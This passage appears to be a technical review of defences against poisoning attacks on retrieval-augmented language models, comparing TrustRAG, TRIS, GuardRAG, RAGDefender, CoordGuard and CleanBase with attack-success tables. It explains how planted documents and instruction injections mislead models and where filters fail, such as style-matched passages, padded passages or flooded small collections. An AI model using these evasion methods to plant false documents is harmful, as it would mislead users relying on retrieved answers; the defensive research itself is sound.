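TrustRAG's published success rates mostly describe a system with two stages, and clustering is only the first. In the second stage, the language model writes a short passage answering the question from memory. It then compares this passage with the surviving documents, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and finally judges whether to trust the documents or its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues tested each stage separately with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. These are the attack success rates on NQ:

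| Documents planted | No defence | Clustering only | Language-model check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 39% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 41% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 36% | 1% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 28% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 18% | 9% |

Of the two stages, clustering provides most of the protection against two or more planted documents. The language-model check is weak in that case, presumably because several documents agree on the false answer, but it is the main protection against a single planted document.

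A second example tests the check on a single planted document. The question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play. One planted passage claims that they have moved to Levi's Stadium, and four clean passages describe the team. The clustering filter kept all five. The check then rejected the planted passage because the model's stored knowledge and a clean passage both placed the Sharks at the SAP Center. With one planted document, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 34% when the check did not use the model's stored knowledge, so this protection is weaker for questions that knowledge doesn't cover.

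The fall from 73% to 50% after clustering looks too large for the filter to explain, because an F1 of about 3 means that it removed the lone planted document for at most one question in ten. Something else in the set-up, such as a different prompt, may have helped. With GPT-4o, clustering reduced the rate only from 39% to 35%, and both stages together reduced it to 4%.

Clustering also seems to contribute little against other attacks that plant one document. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt injection attack that optimises a single passage to match a set of questions. With GPT-4o on NQ, the attack succeeded 41% of the time without a defence, 41% after clustering alone and 1% after both stages.

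Clustering, the faster stage, increased the running time by 30–40%. The full system took about twice as long as an undefended one because it calls the language model three times instead of once.

### The dip at four planted documents

Clustering worked less well against four planted documents than against three or five. This held for all three models Zhou and colleagues tested (Llama, Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o) on all three benchmarks. After clustering, the attack success rate was 11–19% with four planted documents, compared with 2–7% with three and 3–8% with five. The paper does not explain this difference.

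With BGE on NQ, the filter kept the lone clean document for 92% of questions, so it can't often have deleted that document and kept the four planted ones.

A more likely cause is that one planted document differs somewhat from the other three, so K-means may group it with the clean document. The filter keeps both because they have little in common, and the model then receives one planted document and one clean document that may not contain an answer. With five planted documents, there is no clean document for the outlier to join, and with three, two clean documents would outnumber it.

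The arithmetic of K-means also makes strays slightly more likely with four planted documents. Let a be the squared distance between any two of the other planted documents, a′ the stray's squared distance from them, and d the squared distance of any pair that includes a clean document. K-means puts the stray with the clean documents if

a′ > (a + 2d)/3 with four planted documents

a′ > (a + 3d)/4 with three planted documents

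If a is 0.1 and d is 0.8, K-means separates the stray planted document from the others when its cosine similarity to them is below about 0.72 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The difference is small, so the number of clean documents left to read probably matters more.

The counts of surviving documents support this explanation on HotpotQA but not on NQ. Without the copied question, the planted share after filtering on HotpotQA was 6% with four planted documents and 1% with three or five. On NQ it was 7% with three, 8% with four and 10% with five. The NQ shares for three and four are too close to explain why the attack success rate with Mistral Nemo was 2% for three planted documents and 18% for four. In the full system the dip largely disappears, because the language-model check brings the attack success rate for four planted documents down to 1–8%.

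### An independent test

Jin and colleagues tested TrustRAG as a rival to CleanBase, on six collections and with a language model judging whether each reply matched the attacker's answer. They planted five documents per question. These are the results for black-box PoisonedRAG:

| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with TrustRAG | Planted share of the documents left by TrustRAG |
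|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 88% | 1% | 1.0% |
| HotpotQA | 97% | 8% | 0.0% |
| FiQA | 45% | 5% | 0.4% |
| ArguAna | 10% | 14% | 4.8% |
| SciFact | 48% | 16% | 0.0% |
| FEVER | 28% | 17% | 0.4% |

The last column confirms that TrustRAG removed nearly all the planted documents, even on collections its developers had not used. It did just as well against white-box PoisonedRAG, leaving an average planted share of 1.0%, whereas CleanBase missed about a third of those documents. TrustRAG may have the easier task because it compares the planted documents with a few clean ones retrieved for the same question, while CleanBase has to set one threshold for a whole collection.

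On SciFact, 16% of the replies still matched the attacker's answer even though no planted documents were left. The model must have produced these answers without the attacker's help, for instance by guessing wrong on a true-or-false claim. The baseline for the attack success rate is therefore above zero on some collections. Jin and colleagues found that TrustRAG often deletes relevant clean documents, which could also increase the number of wrong guesses.

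TrustRAG's filter failed against the plain instruction, the simplest attack in the study. After filtering, planted documents still made up 87% of the retrieved documents on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 100% on SciFact. This is probably because the attack uses a fixed template, which makes the five documents for a question identical, and K-means can't divide identical points into two meaningful groups. The results on ArguAna fit this explanation. For almost every question in that dataset, the retriever returned four planted documents and one clean one, so K-means could separate them, and the filter removed every planted document.

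Even so, the plain instruction succeeded only 2% of the time on NQ and 14% on SciFact, compared with 95% and 99% without a defence. The second stage evidently caught the documents that clustering had missed. Its prompt tells the model to exclude documents that appear to dictate an answer, as these do. An operator could also fix the problem by deleting exact duplicates before clustering, which would leave one copy for the language-model check to handle.

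### Keeping the largest group instead

TrustRAG assumes that planted documents are unusually alike. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that instead assumes they are a minority of the retrieved documents. It retrieves 50 documents rather than five and embeds them again with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder that differs from the retriever's. K-means then divides them into three groups. The filter keeps the largest group and deletes the rest, or keeps everything if no group is clearly the largest.

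Two further checks follow. One compares the first 20 tokens of each document with the question and deletes the document if they overlap too much, which catches attackers who copy the question. The other asks a language model to answer from memory and deletes documents that strongly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, the document stays. Bin Munir and colleagues tested the checks separately on NQ, with five planted documents per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the answering model:

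| Checks in use | Attack success, black-box | Attack success, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Opening words | 4% | about 71% |
| Language model | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and opening words | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and language model | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

The black-box attack has a low success rate against TRIS mostly because of the check on opening words. Clustering alone only halves the attack's success rate. Clustering matters more against the white-box attack, whose documents don't begin with a copy of the question. Neither clustering nor the language model does well alone against this attack, but together they reduce its success rate to 28%.

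Other figures in the paper suggest why clustering does no better. In a test with reworded questions instead of exact copies, the clustering step removed an average of 17 of the 50 documents retrieved for each NQ question, but about half of the five planted documents survived. The step therefore deleted roughly 50% of the planted documents and 32% of the clean ones, which is only moderately better than deleting documents at random. Because so few of the documents are planted, K-means with three clusters may well divide the clean documents by subject and leave the planted ones in the largest cluster.

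Bin Munir and colleagues also compared TRIS with TrustRAG. With TrustRAG's language-model check switched off, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on NQ, 11% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO. The rates for TRIS were 3%, 14% and 4%. However, Bin Munir and colleagues describe TrustRAG as re-ranking documents by a learned trust score, whereas Zhou and colleagues' filter involves no training and deletes whole groups of documents. The comparison may therefore have used a different algorithm from theirs, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

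### When each rule fails

The rules differ most when planted documents outnumber clean ones. In the worked example, three of the five passages are planted, and TrustRAG's rule deletes them because they form a tight group. A rule that keeps the largest group would keep the three planted passages and delete the two clean ones, which is worse than having no defence.

TRIS failed when it retrieved only five documents. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with three groups and 85% with five, compared with 3–4% when TRIS retrieved ten or more documents. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to K-means being unreliable with so few documents. But the attack planted five documents per question, enough to fill all five places, so there may have been no clean group to keep. TRIS also returns the unfiltered documents if its checks delete everything. If all five documents were planted and began with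 the question, the check on opening words would have deleted them all, and this fallback would have restored them. In the same situation, TrustRAG leaves the model with no documents, so the model has to answer from memory, and the attack mostly fails.

Retrieving more documents makes it harder for an attacker to gain a majority. With 50 retrieved documents, Bin Munir and colleagues raised the number of planted ones from six to 20 per question, and the attack success rate stayed at 4%. But this test covered 25 questions and also used the check on opening words, which could have caught most of the planted documents without any clustering, so it doesn't show that the majority rule would work alone. Twenty similar documents could form the largest of three groups if K-means split the 30 clean ones evenly between the other two.

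The majority rule should have an advantage when only one document is planted, since it deletes any document outside the largest group, whether or not that document resembles another planted one. The experiments with TRIS don't test this advantage, because the attack never succeeded with one planted document among 50, even without a defence.

The majority rule fails if a planted document resembles the clean ones. Bin Munir and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question where the planted passage imitated the style of the genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the key name. The passage fell into the same group as the clean ones and did not repeat the question. The false name was plausible enough that the language model did not strongly contradict it, and the attack succeeded. They found that most of the attacks that still succeed on HotpotQA are of this kind. TrustRAG's filter would also keep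 such a passage if it were the only planted one. If there were several, their similarity to each other could still reveal them, unless the clean passages were just as similar.

Both rules can delete clean documents, but in different cases. TrustRAG may delete several clean pages that repeat one fact in similar words, because they form a tight group. The majority rule would tend to keep them. If only one or two of the retrieved pages contain the correct answer and the rest are merely on topic, the majority rule may delete the useful pages as outliers, though TrustRAG would usually keep them.

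### Does the second encoder help?

Bin Munir and colleagues re-embedded the documents with a different model, MiniLM, because an attacker who optimises a document against the retriever exploits the geometry of that retriever's encoder. This advantage might disappear in another embedding space. To test whether the second encoder made a difference, they replaced MiniLM with Contriever, the retriever's own encoder, and left the rest of the defence unchanged.

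Clustering with MiniLM embeddings instead of Contriever embeddings made little or no measurable difference, which Bin Munir and colleagues report as a negative result about their own design. The attack success rate was 32% with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever on NQ, and 44% and 53% on HotpotQA. With 100 questions, the HotpotQA gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), although a real advantage of several points is also possible. Adding the check on opening words had a much larger effect. When the planted documents copied the question exactly, it reduced the attack success rate from 33% to 3% on NQ and from 44% to 8% on HotpotQA.

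The test used documents that contained a reworded question and were not optimised against Contriever. For such documents, an operator could apparently cluster the embeddings already stored for retrieval instead of computing new ones. The original reason for using a second encoder concerned white-box documents, which the comparison of encoders did not include.

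## Experiments with clustering that adapts to each question

TrustRAG always uses K-means to split the retrieved pages into two groups, and it applies the same similarity thresholds to every question. But one question may retrieve several clean pages that nearly repeat each other, another may retrieve pages with little in common, and often there is no malicious group.

Fixed thresholds also work differently on different collections. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt TrustRAG's clustering filter and ran it on ten documents per question from four collections. It missed at most 1% of the planted documents in each collection, but it deleted 1% of the clean medical abstracts, 15% of the clean Wikipedia passages, 15% of the clean legal contracts and 67% of the clean financial reports. Three other defences, GuardRAG, RAGDefender and CoordGuard, adjust at least part of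 their rules to the documents retrieved for each question.

### How GuardRAG forms groups

Jiao and colleagues designed GuardRAG to retrieve ten documents instead of five, so that some clean ones remain after filtering. If two documents have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, GuardRAG keeps only the higher-ranked one. If the attacker plants identical texts, one copy remains, and clustering alone cannot detect it.

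GuardRAG groups the remaining documents by hierarchical agglomerative clustering. Each document starts as its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within a stopping distance, which GuardRAG calculates separately for each question. GuardRAG uses average linkage, so the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one document from each. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, and a document with no close neighbour stays alone.

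To do so, it finds the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances, δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ … ≤ δₙ. It then finds the largest jump between consecutive values, say from δⱼ to δⱼ₊₁, and sets the threshold halfway:

τ = (δⱼ + δⱼ₊₁) / 2

For the question about Peter Schmeichel, the sorted distances were 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.61, 0.61, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.95. The first five belonged to the planted passages. The largest jump, from 0.36 to 0.61, set the threshold at 0.49. The planted passages merged into one group and the clean ones stayed separate. GuardRAG deleted the group, and the model answered correctly.

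There is always a largest jump, even without an attack, so GuardRAG needs a rule for when to remove nothing. If the threshold exceeds 0.70, GuardRAG resets it to zero, so no documents merge and all of them stay. Jiao and colleagues set this limit at 80% of 0.877, the average distance between clean documents in their calibration.

This rule could also turn the filter off during an attack. In the Schmeichel case, the second-largest jump, from 0.80 to 0.95, comes from a single passage that resembles none of the others. If the planted passages had been less alike, with nearest neighbours 0.47 apart, that jump would have been the largest. The threshold would then have been 0.88, above the limit, so GuardRAG would have kept every passage. White-box documents, which are about 0.5 apart on average, may sometimes be far enough apart for this to happen.

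For the question about Macungie, the largest jump was from 0.57 to 0.82, which gave a threshold of 0.697, just below the limit. Five planted and four clean passages merged, and GuardRAG deleted all nine, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still named the right county, presumably from memory. With a limit of about 0.53, based on the smaller clean distances in Jiao and colleagues' main experiments, GuardRAG would have kept all ten passages, including the planted ones.

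### Choosing the group to delete

GuardRAG considers only groups of three or more documents. It gives each a suspicion score and deletes the one with the highest score:

score = r × log(n + 1) × 1/σ

Here r is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, n is the number of documents in the group, and σ is their average distance from the centre. A group is therefore more suspicious if it is relevant to the question, large and compact.

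In an invented example, ten documents are retrieved. Five are planted and are 0.38 apart, and three are clean documents that repeat a fact and are 0.50 apart. These two groups are 0.75 apart, and the remaining two documents are 0.80 from every other document. The largest jump in nearest-neighbour distances is from 0.50 to 0.80, so the threshold is 0.65, halfway between them, and both groups form clusters.

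| Group | r | n | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.85 | 5 | 0.24 | 6.3 |
| Clean | 0.80 | 3 | 0.29 | 3.8 |

GuardRAG deletes the group with the higher score, which is meant to be the planted one. But the clean group can score higher when its documents are numerous and similar. With three planted documents 0.38 apart and five clean ones 0.42 apart, the clean group would score 5.40 and the planted group 5.37, so GuardRAG would delete the clean group and keep the planted one.

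### GuardRAG's results

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG with five planted documents per question and six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Llama 2. Attack success and accuracy are averages over the six models.

| Attack | Benchmark | Planted documents removed | Clean documents removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 100% | 3% | 4.0% | 87.5% |
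| | NQ | 100% | 6% | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| | MS-MARCO | 95% | 10% | 8.0% | 85.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 99% | 1% | 6.0% | 89.0% |
| | NQ | 98% | 2% | 5.7% | 89.5% |
| | MS-MARCO | 87% | 8% | 16.2% | 79.7% |
| POISONCRAFT | HotpotQA | 99% | 0% | 2.2% | 94.7% |
| | NQ | 98% | 0% | 4.5% | 95.7% |
| | MS-MARCO | 99% | 1% | 2.7% | 94.8% |

The filter runs before the language model and doesn't depend on it, so using six models doesn't test the filter six times. GuardRAG did worst against white-box documents on MS-MARCO, as one would expect from the distances Jiao and colleagues measured.

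Some of the remaining successes may not be real. With GPT-5 on NQ, POISONCRAFT succeeded 13% of the time, yet 99% of the replies contained the correct answer, so at least 12% must have contained both answers. The scoring rule counted these replies as successful attacks.

Without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 77–87% of the time with Llama-2-13B and 23–40% with GPT-4o. GuardRAG reduced these rates to 2–8% and 0–8%, respectively. The best competing defence was ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict each other. With three planted documents, the attack succeeded 12–20% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 0–12% against GuardRAG. On MS-MARCO with Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded 12% of the time against both defences, but ReliabilityRAG answered more questions correctly (86% versus 80%). With five planted documents, the attack succeeded 30–48%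 of the time against ReliabilityRAG. Jiao and colleagues did not compare GuardRAG with TrustRAG or any other clustering defence.

They tested GuardRAG's parts separately on HotpotQA, with Llama-2-13B and three planted documents:

| Defence | Documents retrieved | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 76% | 22% |
| None | 10 | 74% | 26% |
| Clustering and deletion | 5 | 8% | 60% |
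| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3% | 86% |

Most of the protection comes from clustering, since retrieving more documents without a filter barely helps. But wider retrieval probably explains most of the rise in accuracy from 60% to 86%. If three of the five documents are planted, deleting them leaves only two, which may not contain the answer. The full system also removes near-duplicates, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of wider retrieval.

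Adapting the threshold to each question helped too. Each cell below gives the share of planted documents removed, followed by the share of clean ones, with five planted documents per question:

| Threshold | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | 54% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 18% / 7% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 67% / 2% | 64% / 0% | 63% / 11% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 89% / 12% | 85% / 8% | 83% / 24% |
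| Adaptive | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 95% / 10% |

Black-box documents were less than 0.4 apart on average, yet a threshold of 0.5 missed about a third of them. For some questions, the planted documents must have been much further apart than average.

### RAGDefender

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which estimates how many retrieved documents are planted and then decides which to delete. It first uses hierarchical clustering to divide the documents into two groups. It also picks the five most important words by TF-IDF, which favors words that are frequent in a document but rare across the set. If more than half of the documents contain most of these words, RAGDefender assumes that most of the documents are planted and sets N, its estimate of the number planted, to the size of the larger group. Otherwise, it sets N to the size of the smaller group.

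Next, RAGDefender ranks all pairs of documents by cosine similarity and keeps the top N(N − 1)/2, the number of pairs among N documents. Each document's score is the sum of its squared similarities in those pairs, and RAGDefender deletes the N documents with the highest scores. This second step can correct a clustering error because the deleted documents can come from more than one group.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the capital of France, using three key words ("capital", "France" and "city") instead of five. Four planted passages each name a different false capital (Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse or Nice), and a clean one describes Paris as the heart of France. Clustering separates the clean passage from the other four, which are similar enough to form a group despite their different answers. All four planted passages contain at least two of the key words,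 so N is 4. The six most similar pairs all consist of planted passages, and RAGDefender deletes those four.

For HotpotQA, where clean documents may cover several subjects, RAGDefender counts documents instead of clustering them. It calculates each document's mean and median similarity to the others, then sets N to the number of documents for which both values are higher than is typical for the retrieved set.

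Kim and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with between one and six planted documents for each clean one. Against PoisonedRAG with Contriever, their defense kept the average attack success rate to 5–10% on NQ, 9–15% on HotpotQA and 7–12% on MS-MARCO. With six planted documents per clean one on NQ, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with only the first step, 52% with only the second (with N set to half of the documents) and 5% with both.

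RAGDefender's main weakness is that its clustering always produces two non-empty groups. With five documents, N is therefore between one and four, so RAGDefender keeps at least one planted document when all five are planted and removes at least one clean document when none are. Kim and colleagues rule out the first case by assuming that the retriever always returns at least one clean document.

Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of RAGDefender and TrustRAG on PoisonedRAG's own passages for 100 NQ questions, although they used a smaller encoder for RAGDefender than its paper reports. They tested each filter on a mixture of five planted and five clean documents, and then on the five that the retriever ranked highest:

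| Filter | Documents filtered | Planted removed | Clean removed | Planted left per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Five planted, five clean | 99.6% | 12.2% | 0.02 |
| RAGDefender | Five planted, five clean | 88.4% | 5.2% | 0.58 |
| TrustRAG | Top five | 99.0% | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| RAGDefender | Top five | 71.4% | 23.8% | 1.37 |

For 86 of the 100 questions, the top five documents were all planted. RAGDefender can remove at most 80% of the planted documents in those cases, which explains much of its lower score. TrustRAG can delete both of its groups, and it left no documents for 84 questions.

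Tests without an attack have produced opposite results. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on NQ fell by 2% with Gemini and did not measurably change with other models. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) reports that RAGDefender deleted about 79% of the clean documents in the top five, or roughly four out of five. The rule would delete that many if clustering split off one document and most of the five contained the key words.

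The difference may come from how alike the clean documents were. Kim and colleagues used one passage containing the answer and several only loosely related ones. On MS-MARCO, their clean passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.98 for planted ones. In GuardRAG's experiments, clean passages retrieved for the same question had a similarity of about 0.77. The encoders differed, but Kim and colleagues' clean passages were probably much easier to distinguish from planted ones.

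Even so, RAGDefender seems to have deleted many clean documents in one of its own attack tests. Each NQ question had 20 planted documents and five clean ones. RAGDefender detected 94% of the planted ones, or about 19, but its average estimate of N was 21.4, so it must also have deleted two or three of the clean ones.

### Comparing clustering methods

Hierarchical clustering did best in both comparisons of clustering methods. Jiao and colleagues replaced it in GuardRAG with three alternatives that don't need a fixed number of groups either:

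- DBSCAN builds groups from dense regions and treats isolated documents as noise. A document can start or extend a group if at least three documents lie within a set radius.
- Mean Shift moves each point towards the densest region nearby and groups the points that end up in the same place.
- Affinity Propagation repeatedly compares documents until some emerge as representatives, and then assigns the others to them.

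Mean Shift removed fewer planted documents than hierarchical clustering on all three benchmarks. Affinity Propagation deleted many clean documents, and DBSCAN deleted 48% of them on MS-MARCO, compared with 10% for hierarchical clustering. DBSCAN probably deleted so many because it can join two distant documents through a chain of intermediate ones. On MS-MARCO, planted documents lie close to clean ones, so such chains should form easily. Average linkage makes them less likely because it averages all the distances between two groups.

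The comparison favours hierarchical clustering somewhat, because Jiao and colleagues designed the adaptive threshold for it and ran the alternatives with fairly standard settings. They didn't test K-means.

Kim and colleagues compared three clustering algorithms in RAGDefender, using NQ with four planted documents per clean one. The attack succeeded 6% of the time with hierarchical clustering, 16% with K-means and 44% with DBSCAN, averaged over six models. They argue that K-means struggles because it assumes round clusters, while hierarchical clustering can handle groups of different shapes and sizes. DBSCAN may have done badly partly because RAGDefender's rule requires exactly two groups, which DBSCAN often doesn't produce.

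### CoordGuard and the cost of a relative threshold

GuardRAG uses a fixed limit to decide when to do nothing. CoordGuard, the defence in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026), has no such limit. It multiplies the similarity of each pair of documents by the lower of their two similarities to the question. From each product, it subtracts the median product, then divides the result by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the products typically vary. CoordGuard links every pair with a result above 1, and linked documents form a group, which can be as small as two. It scores each group by average similarity, average relevance and the logarithm of size, much as GuardRAG does, and deletes the highest-scoring group.

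Li and colleagues planted three documents for each of 1,000 NQ questions and used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer the questions. They repeated the test with four retrieval seeds. They measured attack success only on questions for which the system retrieved a planted document, and they measured accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
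| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| CoordGuard, always deletes | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, deletes only above a score limit | 33.1% | 31.5% |

CoordGuard stopped the attack better when it always deleted the top group, but the system lost more than a third of its accuracy. It deleted documents for about 90% of the questions that nobody had attacked, because it measures each pair against the others. By definition, about half of the pairs differ from the median by at least the median absolute deviation, so some will nearly always be far enough above the median to form a group.

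The last row uses a score limit that only 20% of clean retrievals exceed. It also differs from the row above in its encoder, using Contriever instead of e5. With Contriever and no limit, attack success was 21.1% and accuracy was 25.4%, so the limit restored most of the lost accuracy but allowed more attacks to succeed. The trade-off was milder on HotpotQA, where always deleting the top group reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

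TrustRAG's clustering did much worse here than in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where it reduced attack success to 3% with three planted documents. One possible reason is that the planted passages shared too few words for TrustRAG's word-overlap test to detect them. Li and colleagues had a model write all three in a single reply, stating the same claim in different forms.

The scoring formula seems to matter less than finding groups at all. When Li and colleagues deleted the same number of documents at random, the attack still succeeded about 47% of the time. Deleting the largest group, the densest group or the group most relevant to the question lowered the success rate to 13–18%, similar to the result with the full score. GuardRAG's score combines the same three properties, so its exact form may not be critical either.

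### Small groups and less repetitive attacks

GuardRAG is designed never to delete a group of one or two documents, so two planted documents can pass unless the clustering groups them with clean ones. Jiao and colleagues did not test two planted documents in their main experiments, which used three or five, although two are often enough to mislead an undefended system.

CoordGuard can delete pairs. Li and colleagues kept the questions and clean documents the same and varied the number of planted documents among the five. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted document, 54% with two and 58% with three. With CoordGuard, the rates were 21%, 7% and 8%. The filter may have deleted some single planted documents along with clean ones they resembled. Allowing groups of two can also remove more clean documents, because pairs of similar clean documents are common.

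Most of these results also depend on attacks that produce several similar passages per question. Kumar and Sahaym point out that this redundancy is a design choice in PoisonedRAG, as is copying the question into each passage. When they removed the copied question from the five planted documents and mixed them with five clean ones, TrustRAG still deleted 98% of the planted documents and RAGDefender deleted 83%. The filters were evidently detecting the remaining similarity between planted documents, which a different attack might not produce.

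PoisonedRAG's planted passages are also short. Kumar and Sahaym made planted medical passages as long as the clean ones by adding shuffled words from clean documents. The retriever still returned 96% of them, and the miss rate of their version of TrustRAG rose from 0% to 83%. RAGDefender's miss rate rose from 0% to 15%, and its loss of clean documents rose from 6% to 36%. The added words presumably made the planted passages less similar to one another. Kumar and Sahaym did not test GuardRAG or CoordGuard, which also rely on that similarity.

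## Experiments that scan the whole document collection

The defences described so far retrieve a few documents for each question and look for a suspicious group among them. An operator can instead search the entire collection in advance and delete such groups, so users wait no longer than usual for an answer. Jin and colleagues found that checking documents after each question raised the answer time from 8.4 seconds to 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG and 162.9 seconds with ReliabilityRAG.

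But the search itself is harder. NQ's 2.7 million passages form about 3.6 trillion pairs, far too many to check directly for groups. The defender also doesn't know which questions the attacker has chosen, and must distinguish planted documents from every set of similar clean pages in the collection, such as short encyclopedia entries written to one pattern.

### How CleanBase finds groups

CleanBase compares documents in three steps:

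1. It embeds every document and links it to the ten others with the highest cosine similarity. One direction is enough, so two documents have a link if either is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. On NQ this leaves at most 27 million links.
2. It draws a random half of the links, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and sets a threshold τ = μ + 2.5σ. It then deletes every link whose similarity does not exceed τ.
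3. It searches the remaining links for cliques, which are sets of three or more documents that all have links to each other, and flags every document in them.

The mean in the second step covers only links between near neighbours, so a pair must be unusually similar even compared with other pairs of similar documents. This is a much stricter test than comparing it with random pairs.

In an invented example, a collection has 20 documents, and each is linked to its four nearest neighbours instead of ten. This gives 60 links:

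| Links | Number | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Among three planted documents | 3 | 0.95 |
| Between two clean near-copies | 1 | 0.93 |
| Other | 28 | 0.65 |
| Other | 28 | 0.55 |

The mean is 0.623 and the standard deviation is 0.099 (for simplicity, calculated from all the links), so τ = 0.623 + 2.5 × 0.099 = 0.87. Four links remain. Three of them connect the three planted documents into a clique, so CleanBase flags those documents. The fourth connects the two near-copies, but two documents are too few for a clique, so CleanBase keeps both.

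A third near-copy, with a similarity of 0.93 to the other two, would raise the threshold to about 0.915 (with 60 links in total). The similarities within both groups would still exceed it, and CleanBase would delete the clean near-copies along with the planted documents because it does not check whether the repeated content is true.

The example also shows how CleanBase can fail on very small collections. If the attacker plants five documents instead of three, they form ten links at 0.95. With the other 50 links split evenly between 0.65 and 0.55, the planted links raise the mean and standard deviation enough to push τ to 1.004. No cosine can exceed 1, so CleanBase would flag nothing.

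Cantelli's inequality explains why. In any distribution, at most 1/(1 + z²) of the values can lie z or more standard deviations above the mean. For z = 2.5 that is 13.8%, but the planted links here make up 16.7%, so they can't all lie that far above the mean. The problem doesn't arise on NQ, because 100 groups of five planted documents have only 1,000 links among themselves, out of at least 13 million. It could matter for a small company handbook or a collection that an attacker has flooded.

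### What the two theorems bound

Jin and colleagues prove an upper bound for each kind of error. One theorem bounds the false-positive rate, the chance that a randomly chosen clean document ends up in a clique. This bound depends on the size of the collection, the number of planted documents, the number of neighbours and p, the probability that two documents exceed the threshold when the attacker did not plant both for the same target.

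The other theorem gives an upper bound on the miss rate, the chance that a randomly chosen planted document ends up outside every clique, when the attacker plants at least three documents per target. The bound depends mainly on s, the chance that the similarity between two documents planted for the same target exceeds the threshold. If unrelated documents rarely displace planted ones from each other's nearest neighbours, the bound is roughly 1 − s³, because three documents need three links to form a clique. For s = 0.9, the bound is 27%. The real miss rate should often be lower, since a document in a group of five could form a clique in any of six trios.

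The theorems assume that the similarities of planted pairs come from one distribution and those of all other pairs from another, but neither distribution needs a particular shape. The proofs also treat the similarities as independent draws. The theorems link two documents only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, which is a stricter rule than the main experiments use.

Independence is a poor assumption for clean documents, because two documents that are both close to a third are usually close to each other. Trios of similar clean documents are therefore much more common than they would be under independence, so the limit on false positives is probably too optimistic. The same dependence probably helps the defender detect planted documents, because it makes cliques among them more likely.

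The bounds are also informative only when p is very small. With ten neighbours on NQ, the bound on false positives stays below 100% only if the average document has fewer than about five unrelated documents whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold, which means p must be below about two in a million. Jin and colleagues say p would be under 1% if similarities followed a bell curve, but at 1% each document would still have nearly 27,000 such matches. The true p is probably far below 1%, because the threshold is set from near neighbours. Still, the experiments give better evidence than the theorems of how CleanBase performs.

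### Results on six collections

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six collections, from SciFact with 5,183 documents to FEVER with 5.4 million. They used nine attacks: five that plant instructions for the model, the two versions of PoisonedRAG, Phantom and GASLITE. For comparison, they ran PromptGuard and DataSentinel, two language models that are trained to detect injected instructions and process each document separately.

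| Detector | Average clean-document loss | Average miss rate, nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 12.6% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 58.0% |

The comparison supports examining documents together. PoisonedRAG's documents state a false answer but contain no instructions to the model, so a detector that checks each document separately has few signs of an attack to find. DataSentinel, which works this way, missed 98% of the documents from PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, while CleanBase missed 6%.

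Clean-document loss averaged 0.2% on SciFact, 0.8% on FiQA, 1.0% on ArguAna, 1.7% on NQ, 3.4% on FEVER and 4.0% on HotpotQA, where it amounts to more than 200,000 passages. The three collections with the highest rates are all large and drawn from Wikipedia, and they may contain more pages written to a common pattern. Size could also matter, since a document in a larger collection is more likely to have two close neighbours.

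Deleting the flagged documents reduced the average attack success rate from 70% to 9%. These are the averages over the six collections for six of the attacks:

| Attack | No defence | CleanBase | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 84.5% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Mixed instructions | 82.0% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 58.3% | 29.5% | 10.7% |
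| Phantom | 40.2% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| GASLITE | 74.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

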